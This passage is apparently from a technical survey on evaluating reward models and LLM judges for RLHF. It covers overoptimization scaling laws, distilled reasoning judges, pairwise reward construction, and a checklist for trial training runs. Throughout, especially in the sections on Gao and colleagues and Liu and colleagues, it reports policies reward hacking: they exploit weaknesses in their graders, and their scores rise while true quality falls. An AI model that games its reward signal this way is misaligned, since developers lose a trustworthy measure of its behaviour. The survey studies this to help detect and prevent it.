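Some errors also matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which answers gain probability when a simplified policy trains on a flawed reward. A wrong score usually does little harm if it is below the policy's average reward, because the answer loses probability anyway. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is common and the best one is rare. Training can stall on the mediocre answer for a long time, and scoring it too low prevents this. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, but for this to hold over longer runs,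 the answers' starting probability must shrink exponentially with the length of training.

Ranking accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues weighted them by their expected harm. This usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Frick and colleagues compared nine reward models by the policies they produced. Each reward model chose among 16 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. The best policy scored 1,216 on a chess-style rating scale, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward.

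Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted these ratings better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. However, the study tested only nine models, and the policies learned from a fixed set of answers, which gave them less opportunity to exploit errors than reinforcement learning would.

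Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores were good predictors of how well a reward model picked the best of several answers. But reinforcement learning results could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, so the top model on a leaderboard may be a poor choice for a particular policy.

### The gold-model method

People can't grade every answer throughout a training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in their place in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This gold model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, defined which answers were good and labelled 100,000 pairs. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and then optimised a policy against each one. The gold model supplied no rewards during this stage. Its grades showed whether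 the policy's answers were really improving by the standard that had produced the labels.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy itself unchanged:

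$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it fall sooner. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distance at which each curve peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

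For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would lower the gold score. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Random noise in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then each point gained in that score means an average gain of half a point in true quality. The gold score would therefore rise more slowly but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and the policy then writes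 answers so long that this is no longer true.

Larger reward models and more labels raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Training for four passes instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much data raised it substantially. A KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from that point, although this could depend on the training settings.

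Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how far a developer can safely optimise with M labelled comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain Δ over the starting policy has an upper limit:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

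K is the KL divergence the policy may use, σ is the spread of gold scores, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more labels can raise the limit, not further optimisation.

Adding labels improves the gold score slowly. In the experiments, the best gold score from best-of-n closely followed the square root of log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000. This 500-fold increase in labels raises the square root by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, a fit using log M itself was almost as good, so the exact curve is uncertain. A developer can't measure p directly, so the formula shows how the optimisation budget should grow but not how large it should be. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

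In all of these experiments, the gold model's scores can show when a policy exploits the smaller reward model, but not when the policy produces answers that the gold model overrates and people would dislike. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Students with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the gold-model method to distilled judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, set to high reasoning effort. Its grades, from 0 to 9, provided about 164,000 training examples for the students, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The team avoided a Qwen3 gold judge because it might have favoured students from its own family.

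Students without reasoning learned to output only the grade. Reasoning students imitated the gold judge's reasoning and grade, then trained with GRPO. If s is the gold grade and ŝ the student's, the reward for a valid grade was

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

An invalid grade earned −1. Missing by one point still earned 0.988 and missing by three earned 0.889, so near misses earned only slightly different rewards. Liu and colleagues remark that reinforcement learning mainly repaired formatting. It reduced malformed outputs, such as those that repeated themselves or never stopped, from 5% to 10% after imitation alone to less than 1%. Most of the student's judgement therefore came from imitation.

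The students then provided the rewards for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) on about 117,000 new prompts. The reward was the expected score, the mean of the student's probability distribution over the ten grades.

The gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts as training progressed. With a reasoning student, a full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, 32 for the policy and 32 for the student.

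The two kinds of student scored similarly on a static test. The team measured agreement with the gold judge's grades using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. The 14B student without reasoning scored 87.8, and the 8B student with reasoning scored 89.3.

The students behaved very differently in policy training. Nearly all the policies eventually received almost the maximum grade from the student they were trained against. But every policy trained against a student without reasoning ended up reward hacking, and its gold score fell as its reward rose. Larger students delayed the fall and let the gold score peak higher, but even the 14B student didn't prevent it. KL penalties at four strengths didn't prevent it either, which is consistent with what Gao and colleagues found.

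With the 4B and 8B reasoning students, the gold score kept rising instead. The 1.7B reasoning student was too weak to sustain this rise. Policies trained against it reached a higher peak gold score than those trained against the 1.7B student without reasoning, and their scores then fell, but less severely.

The policies got high gold scores by writing answers that exploited the judges, so those scores do not show that the answers were better. The experiment is better evidence that the reasoning students closely copied the gold judge, including its weaknesses. A policy that learned to get high scores from the student could therefore also get them from the gold judge.

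### What made the reasoning students different

Liu and colleagues varied the training recipe to find out what produced the high gold scores. In the table, "traces" marks the students that had a warm start.

| Student | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B reasoning, RL only | 85.1 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
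| 8B reasoning, RL only | 86.0 | Stayed low, with reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, traces at low effort | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B reasoning, traces at medium effort | 86.0 | Better than at low effort, worse than at high |
| 4B reasoning, traces at high effort | 85.9 | High |
| 8B reasoning, traces at high effort | 89.3 | High |

Agreement with the gold judge predicts these outcomes poorly. Three students had agreement scores of about 86 but produced three different results. The student with the highest agreement did not reason before scoring but received rubrics that the gold judge wrote for each prompt, and policies trained against it still ended in reward hacking. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well. This experiment is a clear counterexample for judges of different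 designs.

The teacher's reasoning traces seem to have been essential. Without them, reasoning students led to the same kind of reward hacking as students with no reasoning, even though the 4B student lost less than one point of agreement. RM-R1's benchmark results showed only a small benefit from a warm start, so policy training may reveal differences that benchmarks miss. Using traces requires a teacher whose reasoning is available, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b.

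Longer reasoning also helped. The low-effort student wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium-effort student 200 and the high-effort student 982. The low-effort student also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 instead of 164,000, because the team kept only cases where the gold judge's grade matched its grade at high effort. That may partly explain its weakness, but the medium-effort student had as many examples as the high-effort one.

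These comparisons use one gold judge and one family of students. Because the successful policies exploited the judges, the comparisons show which recipes transfer a teacher's preferences most fully, not which would train the most useful chatbot.

### Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

A judge that compares two answers doesn't give either one a score, so GRPO needs a way to convert its verdicts into numbers. Liu and colleagues use the win rate. For a group of G answers to one prompt, the reward for answer i is the share of the other answers it beats:

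$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \succ y_j\,]$$

The average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the answers are, so the training reward can't show whether the policy is improving. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The contrast between reasoning and no reasoning was the same with pairwise judges as with pointwise judges, but training with pairwise judges took about six times as long.

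Another common method compares each answer with a single reference answer and uses the probability of the judge's verdict as the reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works poorly for judges that reason, because these judges give probabilities as extreme as those in *Constitutional AI*. In its test of a judge that graded single answers, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many answers of different quality would earn nearly the same reward.

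Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), counts wins within the group and resolves contradictory verdicts. Suppose a policy writes four answers, and the judge compares each pair eight times. A beats each of the others 8–0. B beats C 7–1, C beats D 6–2, and D beats B 5–3, so B, C and D form a cycle. RRC accepts the most decisive verdicts first and discards any that would contradict the ranking so far. It therefore drops D's narrow win over B and ranks the answers A, B, C, D. Each answer receives a reward of 0.1 for every answer ranked below it.

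| Answer | Wins | Win rate | Advantage from win rate | RRC reward | Advantage from RRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | +1.73 | 0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | −0.58 | 0.2 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.33 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 0.33 | −0.58 | 0.0 | −1.34 |

Training with the plain win rate treats B, C and D alike, while training with RRC makes B more likely and D much less likely. In the team's tests, leaving out the repair lowered the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 0.6 points with a 3B judge and by 1.9 points with an 8B judge.

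Within a group, differences in wins don't generally reflect how much the answers differ in quality, although Wang and colleagues argue that they do. Any consistent ranking of four answers gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, whether the answers are almost identical or very different, so GRPO would push them apart equally hard in both cases.

A variant of RRC avoids this by comparing each answer with a set of anchors, which are answers generated in advance by a fixed reference policy. If A beats seven of eight anchors, B and C beat four each, and D beats three, the advantages are +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. B and C remain tied, and A's clear lead counts for more. But the anchors must suit the policy's level, because the policy learns nothing from a prompt if every answer beats all of them.

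The paper presents anchors as a way to reduce the number of comparisons, which works only when there are few anchors. Comparing eight answers with each other takes 28 comparisons, so anchors save comparisons only if there are three or fewer. The main experiments use eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons for eight answers.

Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3, though only the generative model also learned from the human-written reasons. The table shows results for an 8B policy that reasons before answering and had a win rate of 27.4% before reinforcement learning.

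| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Judge's verdict probability | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| RRC within the group | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| RRC with anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| RRC within the group, eight votes per pair | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
| RRC with anchors, eight votes per pair | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

RRC's advantage appears to come from more than extra judge queries. With 3B reward models and the same number of judge queries, the probability method reached 32.8% with majority voting, while RRC reached 36.4% within the group and 35.8% with anchors. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so the small differences between the two forms of RRC could be chance. It is unclear why the anchor version trained faster despite needing more than twice as many comparisons, since preparing the anchors in advance doesn't explain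 it. GPT-5 graded the answers, so the results could also partly reflect policies exploiting judges, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

### A checklist for a trial run

1. Use the policy that the reward model is meant to train, and make the trial as long as the planned run. The gold scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before accelerating. A test of 100 steps, such as LatentRM's, could end before the policy finds an exploit.

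2. Choose an independent grader before training starts. Unlike the grader in RM-Distiller's main policy tests, it should come from a different model family than the teacher and the student, and it should have had no part in the labelling.

3. Don't rely on a language model alone. One of Liu and colleagues' exploiting policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Include some tasks that a program can check, such as code with unit tests.

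4. Save a checkpoint every 100 steps, as Wang and colleagues did, and grade its answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts. Record the training reward, the independent grade and the average answer length. Report the grades by subject as well, since an average can hide a collapse in one of them.

5. Have people read answers from each checkpoint beside the starting policy's answers, without knowing which is which. If one answer in ten has a particular flaw, a random sample of 30 will include at least one example 96% of the time. Add some of the highest-scoring answers, where exploitation is most likely to appear. Liu and colleagues recognised the exploitation by reading answers, after the gold scores had suggested success.

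6. Treat a sudden jump in any automatic score as a reason to pause and read more answers. The policy may have found a better way to answer, but it may also have found a weakness in the grader.

7. Write down the stopping rule in advance. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the usual pattern, in which training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline, so the reward itself can't show when to stop. With 1,000 held-out prompts, a reasonable rule is to stop when the independent win rate has been more than three points (about its margin of error) below its best value for two checks in a row, and to return to the best checkpoint. If readers find the same exploit in several highly scored answers, stop immediately, whatever the grader reports.

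8. Test the chosen checkpoint on prompts that played no part in choosing it. If the policy has improved too little, have the teacher label fresh answers from that checkpoint, retrain the student and repeat the trial. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k, but they did not test this.
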